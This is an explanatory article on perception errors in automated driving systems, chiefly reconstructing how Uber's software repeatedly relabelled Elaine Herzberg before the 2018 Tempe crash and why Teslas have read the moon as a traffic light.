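# Perceptual errors by driving systems that human drivers do not make

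## How a driving system turns sensor readings into objects

A driving system is a set of sensors and software that steers, brakes or accelerates a car. The part of the software called perception turns sensor readings into a list or map of the things around the car. Perception sometimes makes mistakes that look bizarre to a human driver. One Tesla displayed the moon as a yellow traffic light. Another car stopped for a stop sign printed on a billboard. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. Its software had changed her label between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object.

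Errors like these have different causes. Sometimes the sensors never captured the measurement needed to prevent the error. Sometimes a trained network mislabeled an object, or an engineer's rule discarded good information. Telling these causes apart takes some knowledge of the steps between the sensor and the brakes.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

A driver assistance system steers, brakes or accelerates, but a human driver must supervise it. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are systems of this kind. An automated driving system does the whole driving task on some roads, though a company may put a person on board to watch it during tests. The two differ in the human's role, and the software may do just as much in either case. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as a mode in which the car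 drives all the way to the chosen destination while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over.

Uber's test car was a Volvo XC90 that had Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, as well as an automated driving system added by Uber. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, gives the fullest public account of how the two worked in its *Vehicle Automation Report* on the Tempe crash. Switching on Uber's system switched off Volvo's. The companies said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because Volvo's brake module had no way to rank competing commands.

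### What each sensor measures

A camera records colour, texture and the direction from which light arrives, but not how far the light has travelled. A disc 30 centimetres across at 30 metres covers the same pixels as a disc 3 metres across at 300 metres. The software therefore has to estimate distance from other cues, such as the usual size of that kind of object, the point where it meets the road, the shift between images from two cameras mounted side by side, or the change in the picture as the car moves. Uber's car had ten cameras, including a forward pair for stereo imaging. Distance estimates from these cues are often good, but one based on the usual size of a traffic light will be badly wrong if the object is not a traffic light.

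Radar measures distance by sending out radio waves and timing the echo. The change in the echo's frequency, the Doppler shift, gives speed, but only along the line between the radar and the target. Someone crossing the road at right angles to that line produces almost no Doppler shift. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* that the software must then work out the sideways movement from successive positions or from another sensor.

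Older car radars also have trouble measuring height. Their antennas sit in a horizontal row, and according to *RadarXFormer* (2026) they measure distance, speed and horizontal angle but lack resolution in elevation. Most car radars still have antenna layouts that favour the horizontal, according to *Automotive Elevation Mapping with Interferometric Synthetic Aperture Radar* (2025). A radar without elevation resolution can measure the same distance, bearing and closing speed for a bridge over the road and a lorry standing beneath it. Newer "4D" radars add vertical rows of antennas to measure height as well. Their returns are still sparse, though, and Wu and colleagues list several effects that can create a false target or hide a real one, including echoes that bounce off more than one surface.

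Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and many pulses together produce a cloud of points that traces an object's shape. The single lidar on the roof of Uber's car covered the full circle to a range of more than 100 metres, while the long-range radar beams reached 180 metres but only within a narrow angle. A single scan from this kind of lidar shows an object's position but not its motion, which the system calculates by comparing scans. Lidar also does not record the colour of a lamp, so Uber's car used its forward cameras to read traffic lights.

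Because each kind of sensor has different strengths, many developers combine the readings into one estimate, which is called sensor fusion. This requires a way to settle disagreements between the readings. Uber's software ranked its tracking methods by priority and factored in how recent each observation was. The industry has not agreed on how many kinds of sensor a car needs. Waymo and Tesla both opened robotaxi services in Austin in 2025, but Waymo's cars fused cameras, lidar and radar, while Tesla's used only cameras.

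### One cyclist through the pipeline

Suppose a cyclist is riding in the next lane, 60 metres ahead. In the classic design, the system processes its sensor readings of the cyclist through a chain of separate modules, each passing its result to the next. Engineers usually train the early modules on data and write much of the code for the rest by hand.

The first step is detection, in which a trained network scans the camera image or lidar points and draws a box around each region that seems to hold an object. Classification then gives each box a label. Uber's software used vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other", which covered anything unknown. In many detectors, a single network does both steps. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) explains that developers prefer machine learning for this task because it is hard to specify. Nobody can write a rule that separates every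 cyclist from everything else on a street, so people collect and label many pictures of cyclists to train the network.

Object detection preserves very little of the scene. A typical detector outputs a box and a label and leaves out the surroundings, as Kapse (2026) observes in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*. The later stages often exchange only a few descriptors, such as position, velocity and acceleration, according to *Li-ViP3D++* (2026). If the label is wrong, the downstream modules don't have the original image to check it against.

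Tracking joins the boxes from successive moments into one record, the track, with a position and a velocity. If the cyclist's box moves half a metre in a tenth of a second, she is doing 5 metres a second. Real measurements jitter, so the software smooths them. A common hand-written method is the Kalman filter, which predicts where the box will be next, then moves that prediction part of the way towards the new measurement. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) compared systems including one that used a Kalman filter that assumes constant velocity and two that had trained networks that output the velocity directly. The past positions stored in a track are its tracking history.

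Path prediction estimates where the cyclist will be over the next few seconds. Uber's software combined her tracking history with a "goal" based on her label. It assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a travel lane the goal of moving with traffic in that lane. It gave an "other" object no goal, treated it as stationary, and ignored it as an obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path. Pedestrians outside a crosswalk also had no explicit goal, but the software could predict their path from their observed movement if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. The NTSB describes these as design rules, so the software could follow them correctly and still predict the wrong path.

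The planner compares the predicted paths with the car's own intended path and changes speed or direction where they cross. Classic planners contain many hand-set limits. Uber's, for example, limited braking to 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 g. In Uber's system, a control layer then turned the finished plan into steering and braking commands.

The chain makes crashes easier to investigate because each module leaves an output to inspect, but a mistake in one module can carry through to later ones. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists compounding errors and handcrafted filters among the persistent problems of modular systems. Some developers have moved away from labelled boxes. They use either occupancy, which represents the parts of space that are filled, whatever fills them, or an end-to-end driving network, which maps sensor input to a driving path with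 no hand-written step in between. Tesla moved to an end-to-end network in 2024.

### Thresholds and false alarms

A detector gives each candidate object a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the software keeps the candidates that score above a threshold set by engineers. Lowering the threshold lets in more false positives, which are detections of things that are absent or mislabeled. Raising it causes more false negatives, which are real objects that the system misses. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, because a faint real object and a convincing false detection can get the same score.

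Both kinds of error are common in research systems. Kaul and colleagues ran three of these systems on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, with the threshold set low, at 0.1. AB3DMOT, which used only lidar, produced 36,239 false tracks of cars and missed 3,252 real cars for at least part of the time. For BEVFusion, which also used cameras, the figures were 3,440 and 3,865. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the threshold, because the detectors differ and a score of 0.1 means something different in each. Across the tests, between 65 and 93 per cent of the errors fell below the level that Kaul and colleagues set for a critical error, so most would have done little harm.

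A false positive in the car's path can cause phantom braking, which is sudden slowing when no obstacle ahead requires it. A false negative, or miss, means that the car brakes late or not at all. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), engineers at Intel and Mobileye, concluded in *MTBF Model for AVs* that misses are more dangerous than false positives on a motorway. They calculated that at 130 kilometres an hour, a false positive lasting one second leads to a severe crash only if the car behind is following at less than 20 metres. They also calculated how rare misses must be for a system to match human drivers on German motorways, who have roughly one severe accident in 100,000 hours. The system could have no more than one severe miss in about 20,000 hours.

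Cameras take so many pictures that even a tiny error rate produces frequent errors. At 36 frames a second, a camera takes 129,600 frames an hour. If the detector raises a false alarm in only one frame per million, the car gets a false alarm about every 7.7 hours. With ten such cameras, each erring at that rate, it gets one about every 46 minutes. The target for misses is far stricter, at one bad frame in 20,000 hours, or about one in 2.6 billion frames at this frame rate.

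One remedy for false alarms is to ignore any detection that does not last for several frames. If errors in successive frames were independent, two false alarms in a row would have a probability of one in a trillion, and the car would encounter such a pair about once in 7.7 million hours (880 years) of continuous driving.

A detector's errors in successive frames are not independent, because whatever caused the first error is usually still there a moment later. Salay and colleagues contrast two causes of error in locating an oncoming car. Errors caused by rain or snow can be treated as independent from frame to frame, but errors caused by the way the car's surface reflects recur, because the next frame contains the same surface. Oboril and colleagues ran a lidar detector over 25,200 frames and found severe misses in 17 of them, all from three events. If those 17 had been scattered at random,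 the chance that any two were adjacent would have been about one in ninety.

Some errors last much longer than any reasonable waiting period. In one nuScenes recording, Kaul and colleagues found a phantom vehicle that stayed on the list for 19 seconds, 20 to 25 metres ahead of the car. In a recording from another dataset, a real vehicle in the car's own lane went without a matching detection for about 16 seconds. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated one car following another and found that the length of the gaps between detections affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did. The share of runs without a collision stopped rising once the software detected the car ahead about 75 per cent of the time.

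Waiting also leaves less distance for braking. Uber's developers worried that false alarms would set off violent manoeuvres, so when the software detected an emergency, it held back the planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took control. At 45 miles an hour, the top speed allowed in the Tempe tests, a car covers 20 metres in that second.

### Identity, place and pictures

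The claim that all these errors show the software lacks a stable understanding of objects is too vague to test as it stands, but it suggests at least three abilities that can be tested.

Treating sensor readings as an object involves several abilities that can be tested separately. One is keeping a single identity for the object over time. An investigator can check the log to see whether a track continues when the object passes behind a van or its label changes. Another is locating the object in three-dimensional space, which can be tested by comparing the software's estimates of distance and height with a measured position. A third is distinguishing an object from a picture of it, which can be tested with a printed picture of a stop sign at the roadside. A system may have one of these abilities and lack another. For example, a car with lidar can locate a pedestrian accurately at every moment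 but fail to identify them as the same pedestrian from one moment to the next. An investigator can run these tests without deciding whether software understands things as people do.

Psychologists call part of this, in people, object permanence, which means treating a thing as continuing to exist, and as the same thing, while it is hidden or looks different. Jean Piaget watched whether infants would lift a cloth to reach a hidden toy, and thought object permanence appeared at around eight to ten months. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, found signs of it earlier with a method that didn't require reaching. They let infants watch a screen swing back and forth like a drawbridge until they lost interest, then placed a box behind it. The infants looked longer when the screen swung through the space where the hidden box stood than when it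 stopped against the box.

Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs (1992) proposed in *The reviewing of object files* that adults keep track of what they see using "object files". *Perceived Object Continuity and Spontaneous Retrieval of Features from an Inhibited Object* summarises an object file as a temporary record of an object's features, which the visual system opens when it encounters the object. Continuity in space and time holds the file together, so a person can change their mind about what a distant shape is and still see it as the same object. The closest equivalent in a driving system is the track. In Uber's 2018 software, the track depended on the object's classification. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

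## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: one pedestrian, many labels

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across the northbound side of Mill Avenue in Tempe. The nearest crosswalk was about 115 metres further along the road. Uber's test car was travelling in the right-hand through lane at 44 to 45 miles an hour, with the automated driving system in control and one operator in the driver's seat. The car hit her at 39 miles an hour, and she died at the scene.

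Early reports attributed the crash to darkness. Two months later, *Enabling Pedestrian Safety using Computer Vision Techniques* (2018) still treated it as an unexplained failure to detect the pedestrian, and ran other object detectors on the released dashcam video to see whether they would have detected her. The paper also cited an Intel test in which the company's Mobileye system detected her one second before impact.

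The car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead, and the system kept registering her until the car hit her. She appears in the dashcam video only about two seconds before impact, but NTSB investigators who visited the road at the same hour could see much further than the video suggests.

### What the log records

Uber gave investigators the system's recorded data and a playback of the sensor readings. The table below follows the log in the NTSB's final accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The log lists only changes, so each label and path holds until the next row.

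| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary; not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Stationary; not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the left through lane, next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other (lidar) | Switches between stationary and along the left through lane |
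| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Stationary; not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left through lane, next to the car |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other, meaning unknown (lidar) | Stationary; partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the car's own lane; fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the car's own lane; fully in its path |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Operator takes the steering wheel | |
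| 0 | 39 | Impact | |

The car slowed by a few miles an hour shortly before it hit Herzberg, but only because its route included a right turn at the next intersection. The system had planned that slowdown 3.6 seconds before impact.

The NTSB's documents differ on the first label the software gave the pedestrian. In the *Vehicle Automation Report*, which preceded the final report, the table gives "vehicle", from the radar, while the text gives "other". The *Preliminary Report* of May 2018 listed unknown object, vehicle and bicycle, in that order, and Fortune (2018) repeated that order. The final report gives "vehicle" in both its table and its text. The accounts that don't begin with "vehicle" may start from the lidar, whose first label was "other". The explanation of the crash is the same either way, because neither label led the software to predict that the pedestrian would cross.

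The lidar first detected her at roughly 100 metres, 0.4 seconds after the radar. Few laser pulses land on a person at that distance, which may help explain why the software labelled her "other". The software recorded the lidar's reading as a new object with no history or velocity, so sensor fusion failed to carry over even the speed that the radar had already estimated.

### How the software lost a steady walk

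The NTSB's measurements allow a rough reconstruction of Herzberg's actual movement, which was simple. When the radar first detected her, she was about 3 metres from the kerb of the central median. At 3.9 seconds before impact, she had just entered the left through lane, which began about 6 metres from that kerb. She had therefore walked about 3 metres in 1.7 seconds, a brisk pace of nearly 1.8 metres a second. If she kept walking straight at that speed, she would be about 13 metres from the kerb when the car arrived, inside the car's lane, which ran from about 10 to 14 metres from the kerb.

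So a simple prediction, a straight line through two of her positions at constant velocity, was enough to put her in front of the car almost four seconds ahead. In *Predicting Motion of Vulnerable Road Users using High-Definition Maps and Efficient ConvNets*, a paper from Uber's self-driving group, Chou, Lin and colleagues (2019) note that most trackers assume either constant velocity or random movement, and that such methods fail over longer periods because people walk around obstacles and follow the layout of the street. Over the few seconds that mattered on Mill Avenue, constant velocity would have done well.

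Uber's software had the positions, but its design rules kept it from using them in this way. Under the rule that has drawn the most attention, the software discarded an object's tracking history whenever the object's label changed. By 4.2 seconds before impact, the lidar had been detecting Herzberg for one second, and she had walked nearly 2 metres in that time. The label then switched from "other" to "vehicle", and the software treated her as a vehicle that had just appeared. With only one position, it predicted that she would stay where she was. The same thing happened when the label changed to "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, and several times in between.

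Uber's system treated "other" objects as stationary even when the label lasted. It labeled Herzberg "other" from 5.2 to 4.2 seconds before impact, which was plenty of time to measure a walking speed, but it predicted throughout that she would stay still. Keeping her tracking history when the label changed would not have helped during that second unless Uber had also changed how the system treated unknown objects.

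When the label stayed "vehicle" or "bicycle" for a moment, the software had some tracking history, but it combined that history with the assumed goal of following the lane. At 3.9 seconds before impact, after labeling Herzberg a "vehicle" for 0.3 seconds, it predicted that she would travel along the left through lane, parallel to the car. It predicted the same path at 2.5 seconds, now labeling her a "bicycle", and the log shows no further change for one second. During that second, she walked from around the middle of the left lane to the edge of the car's lane. The tracking history included her sideways movement by then, but this did not outweigh the assumption that bicycles keep to their lanes.

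The discarded history does not explain all of the software's wrong predictions. Between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, the software kept Herzberg's history and its prediction was still wrong. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* presented the loss of history as the worst of the software's faults, since each new label made her a brand new object whose course the car could not calculate. That account is fair for most of the log.

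The software never labeled Herzberg a pedestrian. If it had done so consistently, it might have predicted her path across the road correctly, because it could then have used her observed speed.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, as she reached the edge of the car's lane, her label went back to "other". The software treated her as a stationary obstacle that stuck out into the lane, and it planned to steer around her on the right, which was the direction she was walking. At 1.2 seconds the label returned to "bicycle". Because she was inside the car's lane, the software assigned her the goal of travelling along it, and for the first time it predicted a path that fully overlapped the car's own. This prediction was still wrong about where she was going, but it alerted the software to the danger because she was already in front of the car.

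### Why the car did not brake

Uber's design defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a jerk of more than 5 metres per second cubed. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration or braking changes, and people in the car feel it as a jolt. A low limit on jerk makes the ride comfortable, but the brakes then take longer to reach full force.

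Any such emergency triggered a one-second delay in braking, which Uber had added because it feared false alarms. The NTSB calls this "action suppression". IEEE Spectrum reported that the system alerted the operator at the start of the delay, but according to the NTSB's final report, the alert sounded only when the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact.

After the suppression, if the car could still avoid the collision within the limits, the software would brake as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise, it would sound the alert and begin to slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

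Together, these rules meant that the car would brake hard in very few emergencies. A situation counted as an emergency only if it already required harder braking than the limits allowed. One second later, the car would be nearly 20 metres closer to the hazard and would need to brake harder still. The software could then brake at the limit only if the danger had eased, for example because the obstacle had moved.

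The same limits determine the last moment at which the car could have stopped for Herzberg by ordinary braking. At 45 miles an hour, a car travels at 20.1 metres a second. With jerk capped at 5, the braking takes 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 metres per second squared. Over those 1.4 seconds:

- the car loses ½ × 5 × 1.4² = 4.9 metres a second of speed;
- it covers 20.1 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³) ÷ 6 = 25.9 metres.

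It then has 15.2 metres a second left to lose at the full 7 metres per second squared, which takes another 15.2² ÷ (2 × 7) = 16.5 metres. The total is about 42 metres. A car at a steady 45 miles an hour covers that distance in 2.1 seconds, so braking had to begin about 2.1 seconds before the moment of impact. (The real car was already slowing a little for its turn, which moves the deadline to about 2.2 seconds.)

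The software first labelled Herzberg a "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 50 metres ahead. If it had predicted at that point that the bicycle was crossing, the car could have stopped with a few metres to spare, without triggering the suppression of braking. Less than half a second later, the car could no longer stop in time within the braking limits. From then on, the software would have treated any attempt to stop for her as an emergency and withheld braking for one second.

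The software did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, when the logged speeds put the car about 22 metres from the point of impact. If the software had not suppressed braking then, and the car had braked immediately within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 miles an hour instead of 39. The main reason is the jerk limit, which would have kept the brakes from reaching full force before the impact. With the limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber adopted after the crash, braking at the same moment would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 miles an hour.

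The car could brake harder than either limit allowed. Tempe police found that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that stretch of road. At that rate, with the brakes fully on from the first instant, it would have stopped in about 21 metres, just short of her. *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality* similarly concluded from the preliminary figures that a hard stop would have ended with the car barely touching her or inches away. Real brakes need a moment to build up pressure, so the car probably would not have stopped in time, but any impact would have been much slower.

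### Which parts were learned and which were written by hand

The wrong labels came from machine learning. *What's my role?* (2024), which uses the crash to illustrate a way of modelling responsibility, describes machine-learning components that detected and classified objects and predicted their trajectories. Matt Ranney, who worked on simulation at Uber's self-driving group, gave more detail in the talk *Inside a Self-Driving Uber* (2018). The slides, dated twelve days before the crash, show the usual chain of perception, prediction and planning. In a recorded version of the talk, Ranney called perception "mostly learned models" and prediction "a combination of hand-coded algorithms as well as learned models", and said the developers wanted perception to follow an object over time as the same object.

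No network learned from data the rules that turned the labels into a crash. The NTSB describes them as features of the design: the system discarded an object's history when its label changed, treated "other" objects as stationary, assigned pedestrians no goal, and suppressed braking. A trained model may have produced some of the predicted paths, but it could only use the inputs engineers gave it, and Uber's design withheld the earlier positions each time the label changed.

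The reason the label never became "pedestrian" is less clear. In one part of its final report, the NTSB attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk, because the design did not account for jaywalkers. IEEE Spectrum took this to mean that the software could not label anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere in the report, the NTSB states that the system could detect and identify pedestrians but could not assign them the goal of crossing. The second account fits the rest of the design better, because Uber had rules for handling pedestrians away from a crosswalk, which would be unnecessary if the software could never apply the label there. If that account is right, the trained classifier failed to recognize a person walking beside a bicycle at night, and the missing goal was a separate fault.

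Uber knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks, but its software had no goal for pedestrians who did so. The company's training course for operators covered jaywalking, and trainees practised on a closed track with motorised pedestrian dummies. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers while testing. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

It is normal for a classifier to waver over an unusual object, and the software downstream should be able to cope, for example by slowing the car while the label is unsettled. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022) argues that slowing down would probably have been safe in Tempe, as there were no other cars on the road, and would quite likely have saved Herzberg's life. The timing supports this argument, because her label was unsettled for more than two seconds before the last chance to stop, and even mild braking over that period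 would have given her more time to get across. Slowing down is harder to judge as a general policy, because a car that did so for every unsettled label might slow very often. A narrower rule would be to slow only for objects with unsettled labels that are moving towards the car's path, but this requires information about the object's motion, which the software in Tempe repeatedly discarded.

### What Uber changed, and two simulations

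Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a top speed of 25 miles an hour. By then it had changed most of the rules described above. The software now used all of an object's previous positions to predict its path, even when the label changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross the road away from a crosswalk. Uber had phased out the suppression of braking, raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed, and allowed emergency braking even when it could only soften an impact. It had moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking could stay on during tests. According to the NTSB, Uber had been planning some of its technical changes before the crash.

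Uber told the investigators that removing the suppression had not led to more false alarms. That is encouraging, but the evidence comes from driving at 25 miles an hour or less, while the original fear of false alarms concerned a car that drove at up to 45.

Uber tested its changes by running the sensor data from the crash through a version of its software from September 2018. The new software correctly labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact. It predicted that she would cross into the car's path and began to brake more than 4 seconds before that moment. Uber said this would have prevented the crash.

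The timing is plausible, since 88 metres is twice the distance needed for a full stop even under the old limits. But the simulation does not show which change made the difference. The September software included other modifications not listed here, and it labelled her correctly almost from the start. With a correct and steady label, there was little need for a rule that preserves history when labels change. A more informative test would have fed the old sequence of wrong labels into the new prediction software to see whether it could still predict her path. Uber also ran the simulation itself, after its engineers had already studied the crash closely.

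Trained models were also doing more of the prediction. Chou and colleagues built a network, which Uber tested on its cars, that predicts the future positions of a pedestrian or cyclist. It combines a bird's-eye picture of the map and surrounding traffic with the tracker's estimates of speed, acceleration and turning. The network does not need a hand-written list of goals, but it does need the tracker's velocity estimates. If the tracker started afresh each time the label changed, the network would lose much of its input too.

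Volvo simulated how the factory-fitted system that Uber had switched off would have performed across 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The collision warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and automatic braking would have started 1.4 seconds before. In 17 variations, the car missed her because it slowed enough to give her time to walk clear, without needing to stop completely. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 miles an hour.

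Volvo's model assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, a favourable assumption for a dark road. The car was also travelling at about 43 miles an hour, the highest speed at which Volvo's system could prevent or soften a collision with a pedestrian. But a physical test supports the model's result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard XC90 of the same year at a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, matching the speed of the Tempe car. The Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that in some respects Uber's system was worse at avoiding collisions than the Volvo system it had replaced.

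### What the operator could have seen

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the automated driving system because the operator was visually distracted by a personal phone throughout the trip. It said Uber contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

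A camera inside the car recorded the operator's face. The operator was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the half hour or so that the car was moving on public roads. The last such glance began 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds. Streaming records showed a television programme playing on the operator's phone for the whole trip. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reported that, according to defence lawyers, that phone was on the passenger seat and the operator was looking at a work phone with a messaging program used by Uber employees. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had earlier declined to charge Uber.

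The NTSB treated the distraction as a predictable result of the job. People are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse as the failures become rarer. This operator had completed the same route 73 times with the system in control. In the autumn of 2017 Uber went from two people in each car to one, who did both jobs, partly so that it could run more cars. Supervisors seldom checked the videos from the inward-facing cameras, although their checks over about ten months had caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones.

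Whether an attentive person could have prevented the crash depends on how visible Herzberg was. Four days later, at about the same time of night, Tempe police placed an officer in dark clothes with a bicycle at points along her likely path, while another officer drove the crashed car slowly towards the spot. When the officer with the bicycle stood just off the median kerb, the driver could see them from 194 metres away. This was a best case, since the driver was travelling at 5 miles an hour and knew what to look for. A separate analysis of sight lines found that nothing would have blocked the operator's view of Herzberg from the moment the radar detected her.

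The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. It did not assume that the operator would have noticed her 5.6 seconds before impact, because the car was still finishing a bend and had not yet cleared an overpass, and drivers in a bend tend to keep their eyes on their own lane. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds and about 74 metres before impact. By then Herzberg was in the left through lane, well within the area that a driver normally scans. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight would have stopped in time.

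These figures look cautious. They match the time left before impact minus the 2.1 seconds needed for a full stop, as if the car kept its speed while braking. A car braking at 0.92 g from 44 miles an hour stops in about 21 metres, so a driver could have travelled about 50 metres from the start of the straight before braking, which takes more than two and a half seconds at that speed.

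## The moon read as a yellow traffic light

In the best-known Tesla error, the software seems to have misjudged an object's location, treating the moon, about 384,000 kilometres away, as a yellow traffic light a short distance ahead. Uber's car, by contrast, located Elaine Herzberg correctly but then predicted the wrong path for her.

In July 2021, Tesla owner Jordan Nelson filmed his car's central screen while driving down a highway at twilight. The moon ahead was low and close to full, and Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon, billboards* (2021) described it as unusually yellow. The screen shows a simple drawing of the road and the things the software has detected. According to Udayavani's *Tesla's Autopilot feature mistakes moon for yellow traffic light* (2021), a yellow traffic light suddenly appeared in the drawing, came closer and passed,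 and then another appeared. Nelson posted the clip on Twitter and told Elon Musk that the car "wanted to keep slowing down". Tesla's feature for slowing at signals was then a test version that owners had to switch on.

The only evidence is Nelson's clip and a similar video that another owner posted in reply, with no log from either car. Nelson's clip is good evidence that the car mislabelled the moon, because the lights are visible on its screen, but poor evidence that the car braked. Robitzki's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Moon for Yellow Traffic Light* notes that the car held a steady 64 miles an hour. When asked about this, Nelson said the car only hesitated slightly when a light appeared on the screen, according to SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot System Thinks The Moon Is A Yellow Light*. Both accounts could be true. Slowing at 0.5 metres per second squared for half a second reduces speed by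 about half a mile an hour, which a driver might feel but a display in whole numbers might not show. The AI Incident Database's *Tesla's Autopilot Misidentified the Moon as Yellow Stop Light* lists the slowing as alleged, which seems right.

### Why one picture is not enough

In a camera image, a yellow moon is a disc of about the same size and colour as a yellow traffic signal lens 33 metres away. The moon spans about 0.52 degrees. An object's angular width in radians is roughly its width divided by its distance, so a lens about 30 centimetres across spans 0.3 ÷ 33 = 0.0091 radians, or 0.52 degrees, at that distance.

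The sun looks almost exactly as wide as the moon in the sky and has caused the same error. In a thread on the Tesla Motors Club forum, *AP sees the sun as a Red traffic light at dusk*, an owner described driving on a freeway at 65 miles an hour towards a low sun that wildfire smoke had turned red. The car displayed a red traffic light several times and slowed gradually, as it would for a real one. The owner judged the sun to be about the size of a traffic light seen from 100 feet, or 30 metres, which is close to the calculated distance.

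The moon matches a real traffic light lens only an instant if the car is moving. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers 13.4 metres in a second. The table compares the lens with the moon over that second, assuming the lens hangs 4 metres above the camera and the moon starts at the same height in the view.

| | Lens at the start | Lens after one second | Moon at the start | Moon after one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
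| Distance | 33 m | 19.6 m | 384,000 km | 384,000 km |
| Width in the view | 0.52° | 0.88° | 0.52° | 0.52° |
| Height above the horizontal | 7° | 11.5° | 7° | 7° |

The Earth's rotation moves the moon across the sky by no more than about 0.004 degrees in a second, less than a hundredth of the moon's width. At the 64 miles an hour on Nelson's display, the car would travel nearly 29 metres in that second and end up almost underneath the signal. In a camera that spreads 1,280 pixels over 50 degrees, the signal's lens would grow from about 13 pixels across to about 22, which is easy to measure.

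The growth also gives the distance without any assumption about the object's size. If the car travels a distance *s* while the object's width in the view grows from θ₁ to θ₂, the remaining distance is *s* × θ₁ ÷ (θ₂ − θ₁). For the lens, this is 13.4 × 0.52 ÷ 0.36, or a little over 19 metres. For the moon, θ₂ − θ₁ is zero, so the object is too far away for the method to measure and too far away to be a relevant traffic light.

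A bump or a hill tilts the camera and shifts everything in the view up or down, so the disc's width is a safer guide than its height in the image. The software may also have mistaken the moon for a whole signal rather than one lens. A signal about a metre tall would have to be 110 metres away to span 0.52 degrees, and would appear to grow more slowly than a single lens as the car approached. Even so, at 64 miles an hour its apparent size would increase by about a third in one second. A driving system could check for this growth with a hand-written rule, or with a network that takes in several frames at once.

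### Why the lights kept coming

After the software mislabelled the moon, Nelson's screen showed a stream of traffic lights, each of which approached the car and passed it. The software most likely gave each light a fixed position on the road ahead and moved it towards the car as the car advanced. The moon was still in the image but no longer matched the stored light, so the software created a new one. If the software had instead recalculated the light's position in every frame, the screen would have shown a single light staying at a constant distance ahead of the car.

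A clip from the month before supports this explanation. Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?* described a Tesla Model 3 whose display filled with traffic lights as the car followed a truck carrying switched-off ones at about 80 miles an hour. Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Glitch Makes For Something That Looks Like A Pretty Fun Video Game* reported that the truck carried three lights, and that the screen showed an unbroken stream of them flying from the back of the truck and over the Tesla. The car did not brake hard.

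The label was correct this time, because the truck was carrying traffic lights, but the software treated them as fixed to the road. The cargo looks nothing like the moon, but neither gets closer as the car drives on, and both produced a stream of lights that the car seemed to pass. The display also drew the truck, so the software had detected it but apparently did not connect it to the lights.

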